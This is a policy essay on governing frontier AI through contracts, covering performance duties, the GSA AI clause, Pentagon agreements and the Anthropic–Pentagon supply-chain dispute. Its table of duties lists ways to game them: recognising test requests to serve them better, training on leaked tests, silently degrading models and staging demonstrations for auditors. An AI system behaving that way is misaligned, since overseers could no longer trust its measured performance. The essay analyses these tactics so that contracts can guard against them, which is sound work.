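Some AI governance researchers expect "soft nationalization", in which the United States takes control of the industry gradually through oversight, limits on customers, security rules and perhaps shareholdings, without buying or seizing the companies. They think full nationalization is unlikely because the companies are so large and American policymakers prefer private competition. Critics reply that these obstacles would shrink quickly if the government became seriously worried about superintelligence. The events of 2026 fit the gradual version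 well so far, since Washington has gained a say over testing and customers while ownership has not changed.

Soft nationalisation has no agreed limit, whereas a concession binds the government as well as the company. Without such a contract, Anthropic has no protection against another letter. Gaining that protection may be the best reason for a provider to want a contract, and Washington can offer it by promising when it will not use its powers.

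### The obsolescing bargain

A government's leverage also changes after the contract is signed. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a study of multinational companies, the economist Raymond Vernon called the usual pattern the obsolescing bargain. Before a foreign company builds a mine, it can go elsewhere, so the host country offers generous terms. Once the mine is built, the company cannot move it, so the host can demand more.

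Suppose a mine costs $1 billion to build, lasts ten years, earns $300 million a year and costs $100 million a year to run. Leaving aside interest and profit, the company needs $100 million a year to recover its investment, so it will refuse to build if the tax is above $100 million a year. Once the mine is built, closing it wouldn't recover the $1 billion, so the company will keep digging at any tax below $200 million. The state can almost double the tax without losing the mine, and over time it also learns how to run the mine itself. Chile nationalised its large American-owned copper mines in the year Vernon's book appeared.

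A government that only buys AI, by contrast, seems to have the most bargaining power before it signs, when three leading providers want its business. After that, officials reorganise their work around the provider's product, while the provider builds nothing in the country that the government could seize. The provider's key asset is its next model, which the government can get only by staying on good terms. Seizing the current model would not help for long, because the cost of matching it falls so quickly.

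Research on other industries supports this. In 1987 the political scientist Stephen Kobrin studied several hundred subsidiaries of American manufacturers in developing countries. He found that the companies' bargaining power did not steadily decline as it did in mining, and could even grow where technology kept changing.

The provider's home government is in a different position, because Anthropic's headquarters, much of its staff and many of the machines it uses are in the United States and are about as hard to move as a mine. In June the government set its conditions after the company had paid for training and released the model, which is the order of events Vernon described. Each new model strengthens the provider's position with its customers, but it also gives the US government another chance to refuse permission.

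Washington could secure continuity of service by approving a new model on condition that the provider keeps the previous one available to public agencies for, say, a year. The penalty would then affect the provider's future sales without interrupting the agencies' service. Delaying approval also has drawbacks for the government, though. Five senators warned in August that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese open-weight models.

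### Buyers without a veto

California bought from Anthropic while the federal controls were still in force. *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (Governor Newsom's office, 2026) describes the deal of 29 June, which lets state agencies buy Claude at half price per seat, with free training and help from Anthropic's developers. Cities and counties get the same offer. *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (California Department of Technology, 2026) reports that agencies order through a new central portal and that Claude is the first AI assistant on it. The motor vehicles department uses Claude to shorten waiting times, the health department uses it in administering Medicaid (the public health insurance programme), and two other agencies use it to find and fix flaws in state software.

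California got a discount by offering a large workforce, simple purchasing and the good publicity of a home-state customer. In their announcements, the governor and the department described no duty to keep a model available or to give notice before withdrawing it. A discount also makes it cheaper to become dependent on the model. The state has said that Claude will support its workers and not replace them, which would limit this dependence if departments keep enough staff who can do the work without it.

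California's main leverage is its power to make law. By the governor's count, 33 of the world's 50 leading private AI companies are there, and in 2025 he signed the country's first state law on frontier AI safety. Congress could take much of that power away. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would override state laws on frontier AI safety for three years.

Foreign governments have a harder problem because another state can stop their supply. The June controls cut off every foreign customer overnight, including allies. Fried reports that an official French advisory council on AI called this "the materialization of the kill switch". A foreign government can offer sites, power and access to its market, and a large market such as the European Union could threaten to bar a model from sale. None of this would have helped in June, because Anthropic wanted to serve its foreign customers but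 the law forbade it.

A contract could still specify who bears the cost. Spencer Fane advises customers to demand prompt notice of government orders, lower fees during an interruption, a tested plan for moving to another supplier and the right to use a rival's model in the meantime. A foreign government could write these terms into a concession, and a provider could honour them even under an export ban.

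Buying only from domestic suppliers would avoid the ban, but Alex Karp, the head of the American defence software company Palantir, argues that countries that exclude foreign suppliers can end up with weaker armed forces and only an illusion of sovereignty. Karp has a commercial interest in saying so, because Palantir sells to those countries, but his point is fair wherever the domestic model is much worse.

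Because the N4 road crossed a border, both governments signed the contract with TRAC. A foreign government that wanted a dependable supply of American AI would likewise need the United States to sign its contract, promising to give notice before restricting exports and to let existing services run for a set period.

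## Performance obligations and how they are enforced

Concession contracts set the amount the firm owes for each kind of failure before the service starts, so the grantor does not have to sue and prove its losses every time a train is late. If the firm fails repeatedly, it can also lose the contract.

### From a duty to a deduction

The contract starts with an output specification, which describes the service the public should get and lets the firm decide how to provide it. The drafters then choose an indicator, a countable proxy for the output. They also agree on a measurement method, which sets out who counts, what instruments they use, and which events they leave out.

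Hong Kong's railway had a simple scheme of this kind. MTR Corporation, a listed company with the government as its main shareholder, runs the network under a franchise. Under a scale introduced in 2013, it paid for disruptions of 31 minutes or more if the cause was within its control, such as faulty equipment or staff mistakes. A disruption of up to one hour cost HK$1 million, up to two hours HK$2 million, up to three hours HK$3 million and up to four hours HK$5 million. Each further hour added HK$2.5 million, with a cap of HK$15 million per incident, so a six-hour signal failure cost HK$10 million. The money went into fare discounts.

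MTR paid no penalty for a 30-minute delay, and the cap on penalties was roughly 0.1% of what the company earned from its Hong Kong transport business in a year. The government later raised the cap to HK$25 million.

When the government pays for the service, as in most hospital contracts, it can subtract the sum owed for a missed obligation from its next payment. Otherwise the firm pays liquidated damages, an amount the parties fix in advance as an estimate of the loss. US federal rules require this amount to be a reasonable forecast of the harm, and American courts refuse to enforce one that works as a punishment. A government that cannot forecast the harm will therefore struggle to set an amount.

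Deductions are also useless against a firm that has run out of money. Grantors therefore ask for a performance bond, which is a bank's promise to pay if the firm defaults. Maynilad, which took over the water supply of western Manila in 1997, had to provide a $120 million bond. It fell behind on its fees to the public water authority and in 2003 sought court protection from its creditors. A lower court stopped the authority from collecting on the bond. In 2004 the Philippine Supreme Court reversed that order, because the banks' promise was separate from Maynilad's own debts.

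A rich firm may prefer to pay deductions rather than improve, so many contracts also assign points for failures. A broken hospital lift might add 5 points and a power cut in an operating theatre 50. Once the total over a period such as six months passes a threshold, the grantor can inspect more often and then send a notice of default. The firm gets a cure period to fix the problem. The standard US federal clause for fixed-price contracts allows at least ten days, and concessions often allow longer because lenders want time to rescue their loans. If the firm still fails, the grantor can terminate the contract.

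### Seven duties for an AI provider

A government could write at least seven performance obligations for a frontier AI provider. The main difference between them is who can check them.

| Duty | Who could measure it | How a provider could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The buyer, by sending a test request every minute | Slow the service down without stopping it, or label outages as planned maintenance |
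| Fixed model version | Mostly the provider; a buyer can only repeat old requests and compare the answers | Keep the model's name but compress the weights or change the safeguards |
| Notice before retirement | Anyone | Give notice on time, then run the old model on so few chips that customers leave early |
| Accuracy on the buyer's own tests | The buyer, if it keeps the test cases secret | Train on leaked cases, or recognise test requests and give them better service |
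| Security | Outside testers, but only for the attacks they try | Narrow the scope of the tests and report a high pass rate |
| Incident reports | The provider; investigators can compare them with system logs later | Class incidents as minor, or be slow to "discover" them |
| Access for auditors | The auditors | Show them a prepared demonstration system, or send documents without logs |

Fixed versions are hard to guarantee because a model's answers depend on its safeguards and the software that runs it, as well as on its weights. Providers already sell models with a date in the technical name, but the date only tells customers which weights they are getting. Fable 5, for example, kept its name when it returned in July with a stricter classifier. A contract can't ban such changes, because providers have to fix security flaws quickly, but it can require the provider to log every change to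 the weights, safeguards and serving software and to give the buyer the log.

Providers retire old models because running them takes up chips that newer models could use. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) argues that notice alone is not enough, because a customer still does not know whether the replacement can do the same work. The customer needs to run both models on the same cases while the old one is still available.

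Testing a successor model takes staff as well as time. Suppose an agency's current model gets 98% of cases right and the successor gets 95%. A test of 200 cases for each model would often miss the difference, because the 3-point gap is about 1.6 times the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. With 2,000 cases each, the gap is about five times the standard error, and the test would rarely miss it. If a person needs ten minutes to judge an answer, the larger test takes 667 hours, about a month's work for four people. An agency that prepares its cases and reference answers before the notice arrives can automate most of this work.

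### Pricing an outage

Suppose a government pays a provider $10 million a month and requires 99.9% availability. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so the service may be down for 43.2 of them. If it fails for six hours, or 360 minutes, availability for the month is 99.17% and the outage exceeds the allowance by 316.8 minutes.

The simplest deduction takes back the fee for those minutes. At $231.48 a minute, that is $73,333, or 0.7% of the monthly fee. For Anthropic, it would be about 34 seconds of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Road contracts often charge more for closing a lane at rush hour than at night, and an AI contract could likewise charge more for outages during office hours. If each of those minutes counted ten times, the deduction for a six-hour outage during the working day would be $733,333.

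Commercial cloud agreements usually set deductions in steps. A common step returns 10% of the monthly fee when availability is between 99.0% and 99.9%, which here would be $1 million. This deduction is larger, but it gives the provider less reason to restore service quickly, because it stays the same for six and a half hours after the first 43.2 minutes of an outage.

Whichever formula the parties choose, they need only the fee and the outage's start and end times, which both sides can observe.

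### Pricing a silent fall in quality

Suppose the same government uses the model to check a million benefit claims a month. The provider compresses the weights to save money, and accuracy falls from 98% to 95%. The government now makes 30,000 more mistakes a month, but the deduction is zero because the model still answers every request on time and availability is therefore 100%.

The parties could try to add a quality deduction. Deducting 3% of the fee for a 3-point fall would come to $300,000, but if each mistake costs $100 to correct, the harm is $3 million, and more if some people lose their benefits for months. The parties would have to choose a rate before they knew which mistakes the model would make. They would also need a start date for the deduction, but if the office tests the model once a month, it cannot tell whether the fall began yesterday or four weeks ago.

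Quality can also fall by accident. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults made some of Claude's answers worse while the service kept running. Anthropic reported that 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 were affected in the worst hour. The company's routine tests missed the problem, and user complaints helped it find the cause.

A hidden flaw is harder still, because there may be nothing to measure until someone exploits it. Suppose a flaw would let an attacker copy tax records, causing $200 million in damage, and inspectors have a one-in-ten chance of finding it during the contract. To make the provider bear the expected cost, the deduction for each flaw found would have to be $200 million divided by 0.1, or $2 billion. No provider would sign a contract with that deduction, which is almost 17 years of fees. The provider may not know about the flaw either, in which case the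 threat of a deduction could only make it search harder.

### Effort moves to what the contract measures

Leaving quality out of the formula does more than fail to punish bad quality. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that paying for one task can make a worker neglect another. They assume that the two tasks compete for the worker's effort and that the employer can measure only one of them. The best payment rate for the measured task is then

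b = (B₁ − sB₂) / (1 + k)

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer values extra effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The term s is the unmeasured effort lost for each extra unit of measured effort, and k reflects how much the worker dislikes payments that depend partly on luck.

Suppose an AI contract measures availability but not the search for hidden flaws. If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 1.5 and each extra hour on availability takes half an hour from the search (s = 0.5), the numerator falls from 1 to 0.25. The government should then pay or deduct only a quarter as much for availability as it would if the tasks did not compete. If s were above two-thirds, the best rate would be negative, so the government should attach no deduction to availability. Critics of the MTR scale similarly warned that it would push repair crews to hurry.

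The result depends on the firm doing some of the unmeasured work without being paid for it, out of professional pride or concern for its reputation. Frontier AI providers have a strong reputational reason to do this, since a government usually gets the same model as millions of other customers, who complain when it gets worse. A special version on a classified network has far fewer users to notice a decline. A low deduction rate is therefore safer for the public model than for the classified version, where a government has most at stake.

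Hart, Shleifer and Vishny reached a related result in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997) and applied it to prisons. A private contractor keeps the money it saves and can make any cut that the contract doesn't forbid, so it keeps cutting until an extra dollar of effort saves only one more dollar, c′(e) = 1. For society, it should stop earlier, when c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, where c is the money saved and b is the quality lost through the cuts. In a prison, the contractor might hire cheaper, less experienced guards, and violence might rise.

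The compressed model fits this description. If compression saves the provider $2 million a month but the model's mistakes cost the benefits office $3 million, the provider gains while the two sides together lose $1 million.

In the same model, public managers make fewer harmful cuts because they keep little of the saving, but for the same reason they do less to improve the service. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny therefore favour private contractors where innovation matters a great deal and cuts do limited damage. Innovation clearly matters a great deal in frontier AI. The damage from cuts depends on the work, and would probably be limited in drafting letters but not in choosing military targets.

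### The General Services Administration's AI clause

The GSA's clause on AI purchases, GSAR 552.239-7001, took effect on 19 October 2026 and is the most detailed set of AI duties in US federal buying. The agency issued it as a class deviation, an authorised departure from its own acquisition rules, with formal rulemaking to follow. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts.

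The clause covers purchases where a language model is a material feature and handles government data. These include chatbots, agents and document tools, but not AI that a contractor uses only internally. The clause also overrides conflicting vendor terms, including click-through terms, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Agencies therefore no longer have to start from the vendor's standard terms on data and safeguards. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June draft had already dropped the licence for "any lawful" use.

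The data terms protect the government's inputs and its "usage context", meaning records that reveal how the government works, such as which office asked which questions. The contractor keeps what it developed independently of the contract. When the contract ends, it must delete government data, including any copies inside fine-tuned weights, and document the deletion in writing.

Several of the performance terms match duties in the table:

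- **Incident reports.** A contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. It has seven days to report a change that weakens the model's safeguards, makes its answers worse or increases bias.
- **Access to a successor.** Before replacing a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the agency test the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
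- **The buyer's own tests.** The government may run automated tests on the system its staff actually use.
- **Records of agents' work.** Where an agent records its intermediate steps, the contractor must give the agency a summary. The clause includes a warning that this is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

The seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, so a contractor that rarely tests its model will have few changes to report. The first draft was firmer on side-by-side access, requiring contractors to provide it before discontinuing the old model (Holland & Knight, 2026). "Reasonable efforts" makes a deduction hard to apply, because a breach now depends on how hard the contractor tried rather than on whether the agency got its 30 days.

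Neither Will nor Wiley mentions a payment deduction in the clause. The government's main sanctions are suspension and termination. It may suspend use of a model at any time, whereas under the June draft it could do so only until the contractor fixed the problem. If it terminates for cause, the contractor owes decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the affected order, or up to $30 million on a one-year order at $10 million a month. The clause sets duties, a partial method for measuring performance and a way to end the contract, but it has few sanctions between a warning and stopping the service. An agency that depends on the model will hesitate to suspend or terminate. It could add payment deductions to its own orders, at least for poor availability.

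More than 75 comments on the June draft show why the final version is softer. Palantir, which builds platforms that run other companies' models, asked the GSA to withdraw the clause, calling it irrational to hold a platform responsible for a model it does not control (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia made the opposite complaint, that developers who publish open-weight models would owe duties to a government whose data they never see. PSC (2026), an association of federal contractors, asked for a phased start and a lighter compliance burden.

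The GSA responded by tying subcontractors' duties to the handling of government data and by asking contractors only for "best efforts" in vetting those subcontractors. This is fair to a reseller, but it means no one owes the agency a working replacement when the developer decides to retire a model. The reseller must pass on the notice within five business days and try to arrange access to the successor. A direct contract with the developer, of the kind the Treasury has been exploring, could create a duty to provide a replacement.

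State governments often have much less. *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists analysis of thousands of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah, classes 77% of their provisions as boilerplate. About 3% deal with cybersecurity, 5.3% with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability, although some of the contracts last ten years or more.

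### Performance terms in the military contracts

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were secret until The Intercept sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act and received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for warfighting, intelligence and logistics. Their required deliverables included briefings, tabletop exercises and risk forecasts. These are normal products of a research agreement, and an official can confirm that they arrived, but they provide little evidence of how well a model works when a commander relies on it.

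One document, an amendment numbered P00003, comes closer to a performance indicator. It describes special OpenAI models for national security work that would have "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a Pentagon draft that it rejected, and the Pentagon says the phrase is in none of its active contracts with the company. However, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the government had both signed a paper on 6 February accepting P00003, and that a government lawyer first confirmed that the released text was the final version, then withdrew the confirmation. The version signed on 27 February has the same heading, with the text beneath it blacked out.

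The phrase as drafted could not have supported a deduction, because "minimal" sets no numerical threshold. The Pentagon could easily have set one, since it can count the requests a model refuses, but it would have had much more trouble counting the harmful requests the model should have refused. Holmström and Milgrom's result implies that a provider paid to lower the refusal rate would have a reason to weaken safeguards whose value nobody was measuring.

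The government may also have little money to deduct from, because the $200 million ceiling on each agreement is only the most it may spend. The contract database HigherGov lists a potential award value of $1,999,999 for OpenAI's agreement, about 1% of the ceiling. If that figure is complete, a 10% deduction would be at most $200,000.

The February amendment also has a "System Oversight" section, which could contain audit or reporting duties, but the Pentagon redacted all of it. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to deploy their technology on its classified systems. In a July letter to the Pentagon, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, complained that it had released virtually no details of the terms.

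## The duty to serve and the provider's right to refuse a use

OpenAI and the Pentagon could argue over refusal rates because an AI provider can restrict what its customers do with a model. Utilities mostly cannot restrict how customers use their service, because the duty to serve requires them to supply anyone who asks and pays, continuously and without unjustified discrimination between users.

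### The duty and its limits

English judges first imposed the duty to serve on innkeepers, ferrymen and carriers. An innkeeper with a free room had to take in any traveller who could pay, since the next inn might be a day's journey away. American courts and legislatures later placed similar duties on railways, telephone carriers, and gas and electricity companies. A modern American utility must connect any customer in its territory who meets its published terms, charge similar customers similar rates, and get its regulator's permission before abandoning a service.

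French law relies on two principles of public service, continuity and equality. In 1916, after the First World War had more than tripled the price of coal, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that Bordeaux's gas company had to keep supplying the city and that the city had to bear part of the loss. In 1974 the same court allowed lower ferry fares for residents of the Île de Ré than for visitors, because living on the island is a relevant difference. It rejected a discount for people who lived elsewhere in the same department.

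The common-law duty to serve depends on what kind of business a firm runs, while the French duty depends on whether a public authority has taken responsibility for the service. A government could therefore create a French-style duty for AI by granting a concession.

Both traditions let the operator refuse in four situations:

- **Safety.** A gas company may shut off a leaking pipe at once and justify itself afterwards.
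- **Unlawful use.** The operator need not help a customer break the law.
- **Non-payment.** The operator may disconnect a customer who does not pay, usually after a warning. In 1978 the US Supreme Court required a city-owned utility in Memphis to tell customers how to dispute a bill before it cut them off.
- **Lack of capacity.** A full inn may turn travellers away, and an electricity company that is short of power may ration it.

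None of these lets an operator refuse a lawful use because it disapproves of the customer's purpose.

### A water company, a telephone carrier and an arms maker

A water company may disconnect a factory whose pipes could contaminate the mains, but it may not disconnect one for making landmines. The company has no part in what the factory does with the water and usually knows little about it. An AI provider is more involved, because its model does some of the work. For example, if a ministry asks Claude to choose people to put under surveillance, a model that Anthropic trained makes the selection.

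American telephone law gives decisions about unlawful use to someone other than the carrier. If the police notify a carrier in writing that a customer is using a line for illegal gambling, the carrier must cut the line off after giving the customer reasonable notice, and the customer can challenge the decision in court.

Carriers have had less success with restrictions of their own. AT&T once prohibited customers from attaching the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece and kept a conversation private. In 1956 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". An AI provider could argue under this test that mass surveillance harms the public even when it helps the agency that does it. In the Hush-A-Phone case, though, the regulator and then the court, rather than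 AT&T, decided what counted as harm.

An arms maker has no duty to serve, so it can decline to design a weapon or bid for a contract. Once it has delivered a missile, it has no say in where the army fires it. Governments set the limits on use and attach them to export licences.

Utility law would allow a usage restriction that prevents danger but not one based only on the provider's disapproval. The two restrictions at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon don't fit neatly into either category.

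### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The fullest public account of the dispute is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed the two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those limits were in place when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

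In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction, and Anthropic agreed to drop all but those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI. They had 180 days to do it, as Tillipman notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). Hegseth also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

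Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limit on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude could not yet carry it out reliably and that mistakes could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible practices that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

The limit on autonomous weapons resembles a safety cut-off. The firm that knows the equipment best warns that it will fail in a certain use. That warning lapses when the equipment improves, so the provider would have to justify the limit again for each new model. The limit on surveillance is only partly about safety. Collecting too much is a fault in the product, but whether surveillance law has fallen behind is a question about what the law should forbid, which a utility does not get to decide. Anthropic's refusal was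 not arbitrary, since it had stated the limit from the start and gave its reasons.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, the Pentagon would either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve without its usage limits. The threats implied both that Anthropic was a danger to national security and that it was essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

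The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with the company. He added that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, in effect claiming that a company he had just called a security risk had a duty to serve.

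Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March under two laws. One, from 2010, protects national security systems from sabotage. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers more kinds of products, including those with only incidental information technology, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

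A lawyer for Anthropic told a court in March that at least 100 customers outside the government had already reacted by asking to pause or cancel their contracts, according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center*.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Congress sends challenges under the 2018 law directly to the D.C. Circuit. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military buying during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

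On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on nearly every claim. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, which relied on the claim that Anthropic could access and disable a deployed model. The government no longer maintained that claim, which left only its distrust of a company that had criticised the Pentagon in public. Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, given Anthropic no notice before acting, and failed to meet the 2010 law's requirement to consider milder measures. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from all business with Anthropic.

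The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would take the case. The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

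Under the two rulings, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott.

### What "manipulate" and "deny" mean

In the 2018 law, Congress defined a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. The person's purpose must be to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works. Anthropic had never hidden its restrictions, so the case depended on whether disclosed restrictions could meet this definition.

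Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, concluded that they could. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade association that supported Anthropic, to manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow". On this reading, neither word requires secrecy or a bad motive, and what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A developer that trains a model to refuse a task has therefore arranged its design to decline a use.

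The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) also relied on two factual points. Katsas wrote that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing work for government users more than once, and that a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Both points look weaker in light of the California record. Lin described one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about an operation, and Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection.

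Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the definition as covering "nefarious actors" who commit subversive acts by deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

The text gives both sides some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, which suggests the others need no malice, but the list starts with sabotage, which suggests hostile acts throughout. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. Henderson's reading seems better, because a definition that covers any effective licence term does little to distinguish risky suppliers from stubborn ones.

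The two courts also applied different definitions. The 2010 law that Lin applied requires a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, which is harder to apply to an American company negotiating openly. Each court could therefore be right about the statute it applied.

They disagree more directly on the constitutional question. In the extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years without penalty, and that the Pentagon acted only when the negotiations failed. Lin thought the government's later conduct, including its wish to work with Anthropic on the new Mythos model, made its stated fears hard to believe. Henderson did not reach the question.

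If the D.C. Circuit's reading stands, every usage restriction that works could count as a supply chain risk, including the classifiers that OpenAI runs alongside its model for the Pentagon. The defense secretary would still have to find in writing that an exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available. A provider can keep its right to refuse a use, but it may lose much of its other defense business if it does refuse.

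### Two ways to limit a use

Anthropic wanted to name the prohibited uses in the contract. OpenAI's lawful-use agreement, announced hours after Hegseth's post of 27 February, instead limits surveillance and autonomous weapons by reference to existing laws and Pentagon policies. According to Tillipman, the main difference is who has the authority to interpret the limits. Anthropic would have decided whether a use violated its restrictions, whereas the government decides what the laws cited in OpenAI's agreement permit.

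Public criticism and a user boycott led OpenAI to amend the agreement within days. The new wording provides that, "consistent with applicable laws", the Pentagon shall not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies within the Pentagon would need a new agreement to use its services.

Suppose an analyst asks the model to map everyone in contact with a foreign suspect, and the result includes detailed files on 4,000 Americans. Anthropic could call this mass surveillance regardless of the analyst's intent. Under OpenAI's wording, the government can reply that it meant to study the suspect and that the files were incidental. Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" could make the prohibition ineffective unless the contract defines surveillance or sets rules for incidental files.

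OpenAI says the agreement refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". That wording would protect the limits if Congress or the Pentagon later relaxed the rules, but it would help less if government lawyers read the same rules more loosely.

OpenAI, however, claims more technical control over its models than Anthropic had. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude or alter or shut down a model once it was deployed. Its usage policy therefore depended on the Pentagon keeping its promise, so in this respect the model was more like a delivered missile than a telephone service. OpenAI says its classifiers let it check whether the Pentagon crosses its red lines.

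The Pentagon rejected written limits from Anthropic, which could not enforce them technically, and accepted a deal with OpenAI, which says it can. This suggests that the Pentagon mainly objected to a company having authority over military decisions, since Anthropic had no practical means of interrupting them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

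### Tillipman's case against regulation by contract

Tillipman argues that contracts are a poor way to govern military AI, whichever company writes them.

She starts from the premise that agreements between the Pentagon and individual companies now settle questions that statutes used to settle, such as how far the military may watch Americans. Contracts are made without public debate and bind only the parties who sign them. They can also change overnight. Her example is OpenAI's amendment, which Altman announced on social media after a backlash and without formal legal review.

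She also argues that the government gets to interpret the terms while it is using the model. A commander who thinks a use is lawful will go ahead, and the provider can only object afterwards.

That objection is slow to resolve under an ordinary federal contract. Under the Contract Disputes Act, the provider files a claim with the agency's own contracting officer, who normally has 60 days to decide it or, for claims above $100,000, to set a later date. The provider can then appeal to a board within 90 days or to the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months. It usually has to keep working during the dispute, and if it wins, the remedy is usually money.

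Procurement law works this way because the government's work should not stop every time a supplier complains. A builder who had to pour extra concrete can add up the cost later and recover it with interest. Later payment does not remedy a forbidden use of AI. If an agency spends a week using a model to compile files on protesters, the provider has lost nothing it could bill for, and the protesters have no rights under the contract.

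The Act does not apply to "other transactions" such as Anthropic's July 2025 agreement, so the company had only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI did not identify the contract type when it announced its February 2026 agreement, so outsiders could not tell which remedies it had. If a provider supplies the military through another contractor, such as Palantir, the provider's rights may depend on a separate commercial agreement between the two companies.

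Tillipman argues that termination doesn't solve the problem either, because it withdraws the model altogether, and only after the use has happened. The government also might not accept termination. She cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would use its legal powers to keep the model until it had a replacement.

That leaves technical safeguards, which can stop a use as it happens. Tillipman thinks they may be the most meaningful protection OpenAI has, but Hegseth's instruction to prefer unrestricted models points towards removing them. Altman said the government was tolerating them, and he expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. Tillipman concludes that Congress and the courts should set the limits.

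The premise about remedies is the hardest of these to answer. Anthropic won its most useful victory so far under constitutional and administrative law, and its contract gave it no comparable way to undo the blacklisting.

### What contracts can still do

Congress has not set the limits that Tillipman wants, and a company has to decide now what it will sell. A contractual limit with weak remedies still forces the buyer to state its position, and a breach gives the provider a reason for leaving that customers and employees can understand. Other transaction agreements also let the parties write better remedies than ordinary procurement offers. For example, they could name an arbitrator, allow an order that stops a use, or give an outside auditor access to the records.

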